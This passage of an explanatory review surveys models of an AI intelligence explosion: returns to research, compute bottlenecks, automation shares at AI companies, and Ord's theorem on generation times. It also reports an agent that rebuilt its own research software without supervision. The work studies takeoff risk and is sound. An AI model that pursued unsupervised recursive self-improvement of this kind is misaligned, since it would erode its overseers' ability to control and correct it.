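He also expected both scales to level off, because no program can play better than perfectly. A player who makes a mistake on 1% of moves makes about one mistake every two 50-move games. If half the games contain no mistake, the player scores at least 25% against a perfect opponent, and is therefore at most about 200 points below it. Ken Regan's research put perfect play at around 3600, when the best programs were at 3400 to 3500. This ceiling is much closer than the physical limits on chips.

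Thorstad extends Felten's point to the other fields that Thompson and colleagues studied, where exponential growth in computing power also brought roughly linear gains. He adds that transistors per processor rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and he asks what that could mean.

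This is a serious problem for forecasts of superhuman intelligence, which is Thorstad's target. It is less of a problem for models that only count researchers. Twice as much computing power can run twice as many copies of the same machine researcher, whether or not anyone can make a single machine twice as intelligent. The copies supply twice the labour, apart from the loss to duplication. If research labour did grow only with the logarithm of computing power, Jones's equation with a = 1 and b = 0.2 would become

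dA/dt = constant × A^0.8 ln A

and growth would eventually be slower than exponential. The feedback argument therefore needs machines that are already good enough to do the research. It cannot rely on more computing power to make inadequate ones good enough.

### The burden of proof

Thorstad argues more broadly that advocates of an intelligence explosion have not supported their assumptions about growth. He considers sustained hyperbolic growth an extraordinary claim that requires far more than a demonstration that it is possible. He also rejects the reply that machines might avoid running out of ideas because they are better researchers. In his view, easy discoveries run out because of the nature of the problem, regardless of who works on it. In drug development, for example, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than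 one in the 2000s.

Chalmers based his argument on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that more intelligent designers always produce proportionately more intelligent systems. He supported it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that the difference in their design abilities was fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were most plentiful. He adds that the comparison confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Both criticisms are convincing. The thesis has to hold over many rounds of improvement, and a single example cannot establish that.

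The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more detailed argument in 2014, expressing the rate of improvement as optimisation power (quality-weighted design effort) divided by recalcitrance (the effort needed for each unit of improvement). Jones's b measures how recalcitrance rises as technology advances. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and reaches infinity after 18 months.

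Thorstad examined Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance and found several of them plausible but limited. An AI could improve by reading the whole Library of Congress, for instance, but humanity already has that knowledge and it "has only taken us so far". No single person has read it all, so a machine might find connections that people have missed, but it could get most of the benefit only once.

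The data on chips partly meet Thorstad's demand for evidence. They cover more than 20 doublings, and difficulty rose slowly throughout. But the data concern transistors, and he is right that nobody has a comparable record for intelligence.

### Returns on reinvested thought

Yudkowsky (2013) had already called for evidence of this kind in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He identifies the main question as the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking a machine gains by using its thinking to build larger, faster or better-designed minds. He compares this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron that split an atom led on average to k new ones. The reaction died away if k was below 1 and sustained itself if k was above 1.

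Yudkowsky uses k loosely to sort opinions into three groups. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because returns are logarithmic. For example, a machine that invests 1,000 units of thought gains ln 1,000, or 6.908 units. Investing those as well raises the gain only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. On this view, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one copy would.

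In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. The world economy already grows roughly exponentially by reinvesting what people discover, and machines would gradually raise its growth rate. Yudkowsky attributes approximately this view to Hanson. Yudkowsky himself thinks k could be far above 1, an "intelligence explosion". He argues that gains in intelligence did not become drastically harder as humans evolved, because evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He also argues that past growth understates what machines could do, because people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons.

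The comparison with a reactor is inexact, because a constant k above 1 makes a chain reaction grow exponentially, whereas r above 1 makes growth hyperbolic in Jones's equation. The speed of a reaction also depends on how long each round takes. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged late. If it had reached the same k without needing the late neutrons, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

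Yudkowsky proposed that each side write its view as a curve of returns on investment and state which historical observations would refute it. Bloom and colleagues' data allow such a test for chips. If transistor counts had risen only with the logarithm of research effort, an 18-fold increase in annual effort could not have produced a 3 million-fold improvement. But the number of doublings rose with the logarithm of effort, at about five for each doubling of effort, so supporters of the fizzle view have to specify which quantity they think has logarithmic returns.

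The same data cannot distinguish combustion from explosion because the researchers were all human. They show how progress responded to more people and money, but not how it would respond to researchers that run on the chips they are improving. Recent estimates of r for AI software have a similar limitation, since people did most of that research too.

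## 2021 to 2026: AI software research as the source of the feedback

Solomonoff and Yudkowsky expected machine researchers to multiply or speed up because chips improved. In the 2020s most modellers turned to software improvements, which need no new chips. AI companies keep getting the same results from less computation through better algorithms, training data and code. If AI systems did this work, each improvement would let more of them run on the same chips and look for the next one. Researchers call a runaway form of this feedback a software intelligence explosion.

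*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for studying software first. AI is improving quickly at software research, and a company can start using a better system almost immediately, whereas better hardware has to wait for factories. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the paper, as did staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

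### Research labour on a fixed stock of chips

Suppose that AI does all the research. Let C be the computing power that runs the machine researchers and A the efficiency of their software, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Research labour then equals effective compute, the product of the two:

L = C A

Ord substitutes this into Jones's equation, dA/dt = d L^a A^(1−b), and gets

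dA/dt = d C^a A^(1 + a − b)

The growth exponent is again 1 + a − b, so growth is hyperbolic when r exceeds 1. The fixed stock of chips, C, affects only the constant in front. Doubling it would make progress 2^a times as fast and bring any blow-up date closer, but a larger fixed stock cannot make slower growth hyperbolic.

C is already large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do research that would take a person a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a tenfold margin of error either way. Solomonoff's computer science community had ten thousand members, so one company could run about two thousand such communities. This assumes that an AI with an expert's ability would cost no more to run than today's models.

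One step in Solomonoff's loop was slower because a fall in prices helped only with future purchases, while a software improvement raises the output of every chip already running. Under Solomonoff's assumptions that researchers never duplicate work and ideas never get harder to find (a = 1 and b = 0), p for software is exactly 2. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last, compared with 71% as long in the late stages of the 1985 model. But Solomonoff's community also kept buying hardware. The software loop is limited to the chips available at the start, and researchers need chips for experiments as well as for thinking.

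If A measures efficiency, the machine researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion, and considers it something of a lower bound because the machines could also work on their own intelligence. Chan and colleagues also consider the case where A measures how little computing power a company needs to train a model of a given ability. The same chips then run better researchers rather than more researchers. The equation still holds if effective labour rises in proportion to A, but they call that assumption potentially questionable.

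### Software, chip design and chip production

Feedback can run through hardware as well as software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops and estimates, for each, the chance that progress would accelerate after full automation and how far it could go before reaching physical limits.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone | Possible gain in effective compute |
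|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data, code | About 50% | 10^13-fold |
| Chip technology | Research and design at chip companies | About 65% | A further 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | Mining, building and running factories | About 80% | A further 10^5-fold |

They expect AI companies to automate software first, because the work is entirely digital and the companies have their own data on how people do it. Chip design depends more on specialised knowledge that experts pass on to apprentices, and chip production needs advanced robots. The delays also get longer in that order, from about three months to train a new model to several years to build a factory.

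The odds rise down the table even though the loops get slower. If robots can build every part of a chip factory, as well as more robots, doubling their number doubles their output. Output then grows exponentially without any new ideas, and would grow hyperbolically if the robots improved slightly with each round. For chip technology, Davidson and colleagues start from an r of about 5, close to what Bloom and colleagues' data imply, but reduce it because AI would supply the thinking but not the laboratories. They give software and chip technology together a 75% chance of accelerating, and all three loops a 90% chance. These figures leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

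The possible gains are much more speculative than the order of the loops. Ho and colleagues expected present chip technology to reach only about 200 times the energy efficiency of an H100, so most of a millionfold gain would probably have to come from new kinds of chip.

### Estimates of r for software

Researchers estimate r for software much as they do for chips, by comparing its rate of improvement with the growth of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published results. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) makes this comparison in several fields of AI. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts from computer vision, and Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) use computer chess. *The software intelligence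 explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures research effort by the number of published papers.

| Source | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | About 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 |
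| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges also include values below 1. The estimates are also not independent, because Eth and Davidson drew heavily on the same earlier work as Davidson and Houlden. The agreement between their estimates therefore adds little evidence.

Chan and colleagues calculate how fast progress would become if such values held after full automation. They average Ho and Whitfill's results to get a = 1.40 and b = 1.01, which makes p 1.39. Software improvements now double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. Each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, and after nine doublings, or 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. If the doublings continued without limit, efficiency would become infinite about two months later.

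The 17-month figure depends on an odd value of a, 1.40. In Jones's theory a is at most 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would multiply progress by 2.6. The historical record mainly determines the ratio of a to b, but the speed of an explosion depends on the difference between them. Keeping r the same but setting a to 1 increases the time needed for tenfold progress from 17 months to 23. Setting a to 0.5 increases it to 44 months.

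The data behind r are also poor. Ho and Whitfill point out that counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields. For example, one of the main features of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from computer vision. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would raise the estimate of r. Accounting for the rapid growth in computing power would lower it. Some software improvements, including the Transformer, are far more useful in large models, and Chan and colleagues warn that studies may credit software with gains that required more chips.

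Even perfect data would not show that Jones's equation holds in an explosion, because economists have tested it where research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year. If AI suddenly supplied millions of researchers, the equation would predict an almost immediate leap in software, but the researchers would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. Ho and Whitfill therefore want companies to randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and see how much each group discovers.

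### Whether researchers can replace experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which requires chips. The software feedback loop adds automated researchers without adding chips, so a million of them might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Whether this shortage matters depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company will use σ% more computing per researcher. A high σ means that either input can easily stand in for the other. Let K be the computing power used for experiments and γ its weight in research. Total research effort is then

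F = [γK^s + (1 − γ)L^s]^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ L^(1−γ). In the table, K stays at 1, both inputs have equal weight and only labour increases.

| Research labour (L) | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

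When σ is below 1, effort has a limit, and in the table even unlimited labour can only double effort. When σ is above 1, effort eventually rises in proportion to labour, and the shortage of chips reduces it only by a constant factor.

In the notation of Jones's equation, software growth then explodes under these conditions:

- σ above 1: r > 1
- σ equal to 1: (1 − γ)r > 1
- σ below 1: b < 0

The last condition is that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion. If σ is below 1, a high r does not help to produce one.

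To estimate σ, they collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, Google's DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Comparing the two changes gives σ = 2.58, which means researchers can readily replace computing power.

But research at the frontier may need experiments nearly as large as the newest models, and those models kept growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, replacing a company's raw computing power with the number of frontier-sized experiments it could afford. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and the new estimate of σ was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without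 extra experiments.

Better software does not relieve this second kind of shortage. It reduces the computing power an experiment needs but makes frontier models more powerful by the same factor, so a company can still do only the same number of frontier-sized runs. Small experiments help if researchers can extrapolate from them. A team that learns as much from a run a thousandth of the size can do a thousand experiments with the computing power of one. But this is a one-time gain, which growing numbers of researchers would soon use up. To remove the bottleneck permanently, they would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

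Neither estimate of σ deserves much confidence. The companies do not publish how much computing they use for research. Whitfill and Wu therefore took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate rests on better data, but it should not have changed so much when they added the size of the frontier models to the calculation.

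Ho and Whitfill work through the middle case, σ = 1, and estimate that about two-thirds of AI research spending goes on computing. If AI multiplies only the labour, r falls to a third of its value. The central estimate drops from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. This objection is more damaging than the rising difficulty of ideas because it needs no extreme assumption about σ.

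They also estimate r from OpenAI's inputs instead of published papers. Since late 2022, the company's spending on computing has grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models has improved about threefold a year across the industry. Weighting the two inputs by their shares of spending gives an r of about 0.96 when both grow together, and about 0.3 when only labour grows.

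### Tasks that resist automation

All these calculations assume that AI can do every part of the research. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied economic growth when AI can do only some of the work. Tadepalli explains that they emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth because the tasks still done by people eventually hold back the rest, which economists call a Baumol effect.

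Tadepalli applies their model to AI research and reaches a less strict condition. Tadepalli objects to treating labour as a single quantity, because Jones's equation then implies that enough first-year computer science students could always outperform Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The new model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work a chip does on those tasks.

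Let H be the number of human researchers and α the share of tasks that AI can do. Even with unlimited machine labour on those tasks, total research cannot exceed

H / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ now measures how easily one research task can replace another. If σ is zero, so that every task is indispensable, automating nine-tenths of the tasks allows at most a tenfold increase, which is Thorstad's figure. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61, at which the ceiling is about 6 times the human level when AI can do half the tasks, 370 times at nine-tenths and 130,000 times at 99%. AI never has to take over the last task. An explosion remains possible as long as the human share keeps shrinking fast enough.

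Greater capability doesn't help without greater efficiency, because a fixed stock of chips would have to be spread over more and more tasks. The model therefore has separate values of r for efficiency and capability, and growth is hyperbolic only if both exceed 1.

For efficiency, r is only just high enough. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year while staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07. For capability, the paper uses the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and the lengths of METR's test tasks suggest that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the progress that came from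 more computing power, the paper estimates r for capability at 3.45.

Both figures are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the range of published evidence. Growth exploded in 49% of them. Insufficient efficiency alone prevented it in 37%, insufficient capability alone in 7%, and both together in the remaining 7%. The 49% depends on the ranges chosen, so Tadepalli stresses that it is not a probability.

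Almost half the uncertainty comes from the rate at which efficiency improves. The falling prices of openly available models imply a 3.2-fold improvement per year, after correcting for cheaper hardware. Hans Gundlach and colleagues instead retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a factor of about 2.6, or about 9% a year, came from changes that did not depend on scale. If most software progress needs ever larger models, a fixed stock of chips would produce much less of it, and efficiency would fail the test by a wide margin.

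The model also omits the computing power needed for experiments. The 49% therefore does not take the compute objection into account at all.

### What AI companies measured in 2026

AI companies now report how much of their research is done by AI. According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a few percent of the code that Anthropic approved in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI reports using AI in practically every part of the company, and Google reports using it in almost all work on code, technical design and research ideas. However, OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks, taken from the company's own research, that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

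The companies' figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster the work goes. In a July report, METR (2026) cites two surveys in which researchers estimated their own productivity gains. Anthropic's staff reported about a fourfold gain with the Mythos Preview model, and METR's own survey found about a twofold gain. Both surveys come with strong warnings to interpret the estimates cautiously. Even a true fourfold gain in labour would raise total research effort by only 59% if computing accounts for two-thirds of the input and σ is 1.

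Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains from automation are still too small to set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. They take this threshold from Tom Cunningham and colleagues' *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (July 2026). AI reaches the threshold when it can accelerate progress without any growth in human labour or computing power.

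Outsiders can do little to check this judgement because the companies' reports are incomplete and uneven. A better estimate of r would require figures on how each company divides its research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

Progress across the industry had sped up before most of this automation took place. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight lines, hyperbolas and other curves to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, caused by the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, reports that time horizons on METR's measure grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. The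 post predicts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning, the method used to train reasoning models, takes up a sizable part of spending on computing.

A new method of this kind can raise the growth rate once, after which growth is faster but still exponential. Automation can also cause a large jump followed by a slowdown. Suppose AI takes over the research and at first makes it ten times as fast, but r is only 0.7 (a = 0.7 and b = 1). A doubling of efficiency that used to take 4.5 months now takes two weeks, and each later doubling takes 23% longer than the one before. After 17 months, progress is back to its original pace.

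In those 17 months, software would have doubled 11 times. The hyperbolic path that Chan and colleagues calculated has only nine doublings in the same period, because it starts at today's pace. Comparing total progress would therefore misidentify the explosive case. Each doubling takes less time than the last on the hyperbolic path and more time in the other case, but it would be hard to tell which is happening from a few months of data from a company that is also buying chips and hiring people.

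### The forecasts of the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Tadepalli lists its forecast among those that use Jones's equation, but Davidson and Houlden note that it relies less on r than their own model does. The forecasters estimate how long people would need to develop superhuman AI without help from AI, then adjust for how much AI speeds up the research. If people needed ten more years and AI made research ten times as fast on average, the work would take one year. This method gives a date for a given level of ability, so it does not require a blow-up and can allow for AI with better judgement about which research to pursue.

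As Whitfill and Wu note, the scenario has superintelligence emerging by 2027 from AI's work on its own improvement.

A date calculated this way is very sensitive to the assumed speed-up. If the true speed-up in the example were threefold instead of tenfold, the ten years of work would take more than three years, even if AI wrote all the code.

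## 2026: how long each round of improvement takes

Most of the equations so far assume that every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a factory has to make a better chip, or a company has to train a better model, before that chip or model can help with the next improvement. In August 2026 Ord argued that this wait determines whether growth can reach infinity, and that the size of each improvement hardly matters.

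### Why the rounds must keep getting shorter

Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker also builds in rounds. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. A continuous equation describes the noise well because these steps are so short, whereas a step in AI research can last months or years.

Ord calls the time needed to go once round the loop the generation time, a term that biologists use for populations and physicists for chain reactions. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and Aₙ the level of computing power (or AI capability) at the end of it. Ord proves that A reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

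- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total
- the gains in A add up without limit

If the generation times add up without limit, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If the total gain is bounded, A stays below a fixed level however many rounds there are. If the generation times have a finite sum and the gains add up without limit, A passes any given level after finitely many rounds, all of which end before the date reached by adding the sum of the generation times to the start date.

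Ever-shorter rounds lead to a singularity only if their total length is finite. If the nth round takes 1/n years, like the doublings in the earlier x ln x example, the total grows without limit, though slowly: the first million rounds take 14.4 years. If the nth round takes 1/2ⁿ years, infinitely many rounds fit into one year. Any constant percentage reduction also gives a finite total. If each round is 10% shorter than the last, all of them together take ten times as long as the first.

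Ord uses two extreme cases to show how little the gains matter. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second process ever reaches infinity, and if A starts at 1, it takes about 101 years to do so. After four rounds, or about 2.1 years, it has reached only 3.1, while the first process, also starting at 1, has passed 10^619. The theorem is correct, but it is a poor guide to which process would be more dramatic to live through.

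Doubling times can't replace generation times in this test. Suppose each round takes one year and squares A, starting from 2. A then rises to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and its average doubling time is 12 months in the first year, then 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The doubling times halve as in Yudkowsky's series, but each one applies for a whole year, so A is finite at every date.

### The halving series with a minimum round

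Yudkowsky's series of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on meets both conditions, but only if the rounds can shrink forever. The total time can be finite even if the machines' speed doesn't double each round. If the first round takes two years and the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, infinitely many rounds take about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total time is infinite.

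Solomonoff's 1985 equations treat improvement as continuous rather than as a series of rounds. A fixed delay anywhere in their feedback loop would keep growth from becoming infinite in a finite time. The 1960 population equation has the same flaw, since it ignores the delay of well over a decade before children grow up and have children of their own.

Now suppose that no round in the halving series can take less than three months. The first four rounds take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, or 3.75 years in total, and every later round takes three months. If each later round still doubles computing power, it grows at a steady rate of 16-fold a year. The table gives the years needed to reach three of the ceilings discussed earlier: the limit of present chip technology on price-performance (2,200 times the starting level), an intermediate level, and Lloyd's limit for ordinary matter (10^24).

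| Ceiling, as a multiple of the start | Steady two-year doublings | One-year minimum | Three-month minimum | One-month minimum | No minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,200 | 22 | 12 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 10^10 | 66 | 34 | 11 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| 10^24 | 159 | 81 | 23 | 10 | 4.0 |

If each round of improvement takes at least a year, feedback roughly halves the wait. If the minimum is one month, computing power grows ten billion-fold in little more than six years. The argument therefore rules out infinite computing power in every column except the last, but it allows growth that most people would call an explosion.

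Ord expects roughly this pattern, in four phases. At first people do the research, and growth is exponential at a human pace. AI then takes over more of the work and shortens the rounds, so the growth rate rises. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, at a machine pace. Finally, growth levels off as it nears a ceiling. In the series with a minimum round of three months and a ceiling of 10^10, growth accelerates only during the first 4 of 33 doublings, and the machine-paced phase lasts about seven years. A hyperbola fitted to the accelerating phase would predict the next few months well but would be far off after that.

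The steady 16-fold growth depends on each round bringing only one doubling. Ord finds a fixed percentage gain per round quite plausible, but says that other patterns are possible. Yudkowsky's own assumptions suggest a much faster pattern. After 3.75 years the machines run at 16 times human speed, so a three-month round gives them four subjective years, enough for two doublings. They then run at 64 times human speed, and the next round gives them 16 subjective years and eight doublings. The round after that would give them time for 2,048 doublings, and they would pass Lloyd's limit before the end of year 4.5, about six months later than without the three-month minimum.

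That requires researchers to design chips 2,048 generations ahead without making any of the chips in between. As Sullivan pointed out in 1998, engineers need each generation of chips to design and test the next. But designing two or three generations ahead is much less absurd, and would be enough to make growth considerably faster than 16-fold a year. Growth depends on both the length of a round and the progress possible within it, but Ord's condition on time includes only the length.

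### Measured times for factories, chips and training

Ord gives a wide range of loop times. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, would take decades. Designing a better way to train models takes months. A model can redesign its own scaffold, the software that gives it tools and organises its work, in seconds.

Factories are the best-measured part of the hardware loop. In *No Permits, No Fabs*, VerWey (2021) examined about 635 chip factories built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. On average, 682 days passed between the start of construction and the start of production, not counting time for permits. In the United States, the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. In Taiwan, home of the leading manufacturer, it was 610 days in the 1990s and 642 in the 2010s.

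Over those three decades, transistors per chip rose roughly 30,000-fold, but factories took no less time to build. Better chips have not shortened this part of the loop so far, though robots might build factories faster than people have. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in 2026 that a new factory takes two to three years to build, with "no shortcuts", and another one to two years to increase production, according to SemiWiki. Permits and design add to the total. Semiconductor Digest gives 38 months for an American factory from permits to first production, 34 months for a European one, and about 20 months for a very large factory in Taiwan.

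Companies can often upgrade existing factories instead of building new ones, and they work on several generations of chips at once. If every doubling of computing power needed a new factory, the halving series would fail at its second step, because a factory takes more than one year to build. VerWey notes that the industry used to introduce a new generation every 12 to 18 months, less time than it took to build a factory. A chip can take longer than that to design, because work on successive generations overlaps. The overlap makes new chips arrive more often, but each chip still can't be made until the designs and equipment it depends on are ready.

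Epoch AI estimates from 38 frontier language models that training runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. A very long run is a poor investment, because a company that starts later with better chips and algorithms can overtake it. Epoch AI puts the longest sensible run at about nine months and expects developers to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. But faster progress would give companies a reason to choose shorter runs.

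Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that training runs could get shorter as software improves. When better software halves the computation needed to train a model, a company usually uses the saving to train a more capable model, but it could instead train an equally capable one in half the time. Without retraining, software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles in Forethought's median case. With retraining, a sixth doubling would be needed to halve the training time, so the acceleration would take only about 20% longer.

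That estimate assumes companies gradually shorten their training runs as AI takes over the research. If automation came suddenly, while a run still took 100 days, retraining would cause a more serious delay. One of Forethought's simple models reaches infinity in 5 months without retraining, 10 months if training runs start at 30 days, and 16 months if they start at 100 days.

Forethought's answer and Ord's theorem are compatible, because the training runs in Forethought's argument shrink by a constant percentage with each set of improvements, as the theorem requires. The disagreement is about how short the runs can get. If each halving takes six doublings of software, a three-month run would shrink to one day after about 39 doublings. That is close to the maximum total gain from software, which Davidson and colleagues estimate at 10^13-fold. A minimum of one day would therefore hardly matter,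 but runs would reach a minimum of one month after fewer than ten doublings. Nobody has measured the minimum, which depends on how many training steps have to happen in sequence.

Changes to a scaffold need no training. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the company Weco had an agent rebuild its own research software in eight days without supervision, which Weco called "the first experimental evidence of consistent recursive self-improvement". Eight days is far shorter than a training run, though the agent may have gone through many rounds in that time. Ord objects that such fast loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and he expects the gains to run out quickly because the model itself doesn't change.

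### Growth under a fixed delay

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, put a delay into the equation for AI software. Research labour at time t depends on the software of D months earlier, because companies need time to deploy each improvement, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the software of today:

dA/dt = constant × A(t)^(1−b) × A(t − D)^a

They prove that A never becomes infinite if D is above zero, whatever the returns to research. During the first D months, research labour depends only on software that existed at the start, so growth in that period is finite. The same reasoning applies to every later period of D months.

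If r is above 1, however, growth becomes double exponential in the long run, with the logarithm of A multiplied by r every D months. Growth speeds up because the extra researchers who arrive during one delay make a larger percentage gain in the next. With a delay of three months and the values that Chan and colleagues use (a = 1.40 and b = 1.01), the logarithm eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. A thousandfold gain would then become a millionfold gain in 6.4 months, and a trillionfold gain 6.4 months later.

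Under the equation, growth takes a while to reach that pace. The table starts from a growth rate equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months.

| Gain in software efficiency | Months, no delay | Months, three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 10 | 16 |
| 1,000-fold | 15.5 | 33 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 16.6 | 43 |
| Infinite | 16.7 | never |

The version without a delay reaches infinity about two months earlier than the path calculated from the same values in the previous section. On that path the first doubling took a full 4.5 months, whereas here the growth rate starts at that level and rises during the first doubling. When the version without a delay reaches infinity, the delayed version has improved only about tenfold. A three-month delay, which few people in the industry would consider long, therefore completely changes the forecast for the second year. The delayed version still improves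 a millionfold in under four years, if nothing else intervenes.

Li and colleagues warn that their proof does not cover systems in which some improvements take effect instantly. More efficient ways of running a model, for example, can spread much faster than a newly trained model. In Ord's version, such improvements lower the minimum time per round but don't remove it, because even the quickest change takes some time to find and install.

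Ord's view, as summarised in his July 2026 interview with Wiblin, is that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, with the stress on "probably". The theorem alone does not support such a strong conclusion. Ord is careful on this point in his paper, and adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would pack a decade of AI progress into each year and bring many of the same dangers as an explosion.

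The length of each round may also vary by chance. In a separate model without a delay, Li and colleagues have ideas arrive at random, at an average rate that rises as software improves. If every idea improves software by 1%, there is a 90% chance that the blow-up occurs between 15.5 and 17.9 months after the start. If every idea doubles efficiency, the range widens to 9.7 to 31.9 months. The blow-up date therefore can't be predicted precisely in a field that depends on a few large breakthroughs, even when its equation is known exactly.

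Such a field would also give little warning. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who knows the starting pace and how much each idea would speed up the next, and must decide whether progress is accelerating or steady. If each idea doubles efficiency, the observer needs to see nine ideas to keep the chance of error within 5%. In an accelerating world, this takes 17.3 months on average and leaves an average of 1.7 months before the infinity. Real observers know neither the starting pace nor the size of the speed-up. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows. These figures would show directly whether rounds are getting shorter, but not how short they can become.

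### Infinities that come from the measure

Ord's second condition, that the gains add up without limit, depends on what A measures. For example, A could measure the average time a machine works between mistakes. A machine that makes 10 mistakes in every 100 hours averages 10 hours between mistakes. If engineers remove two of those mistakes each year, the figures are as follows.

| Year | Mistakes per 100 hours | Average hours between mistakes |
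|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 25 |
| 4 | 2 | 50 |
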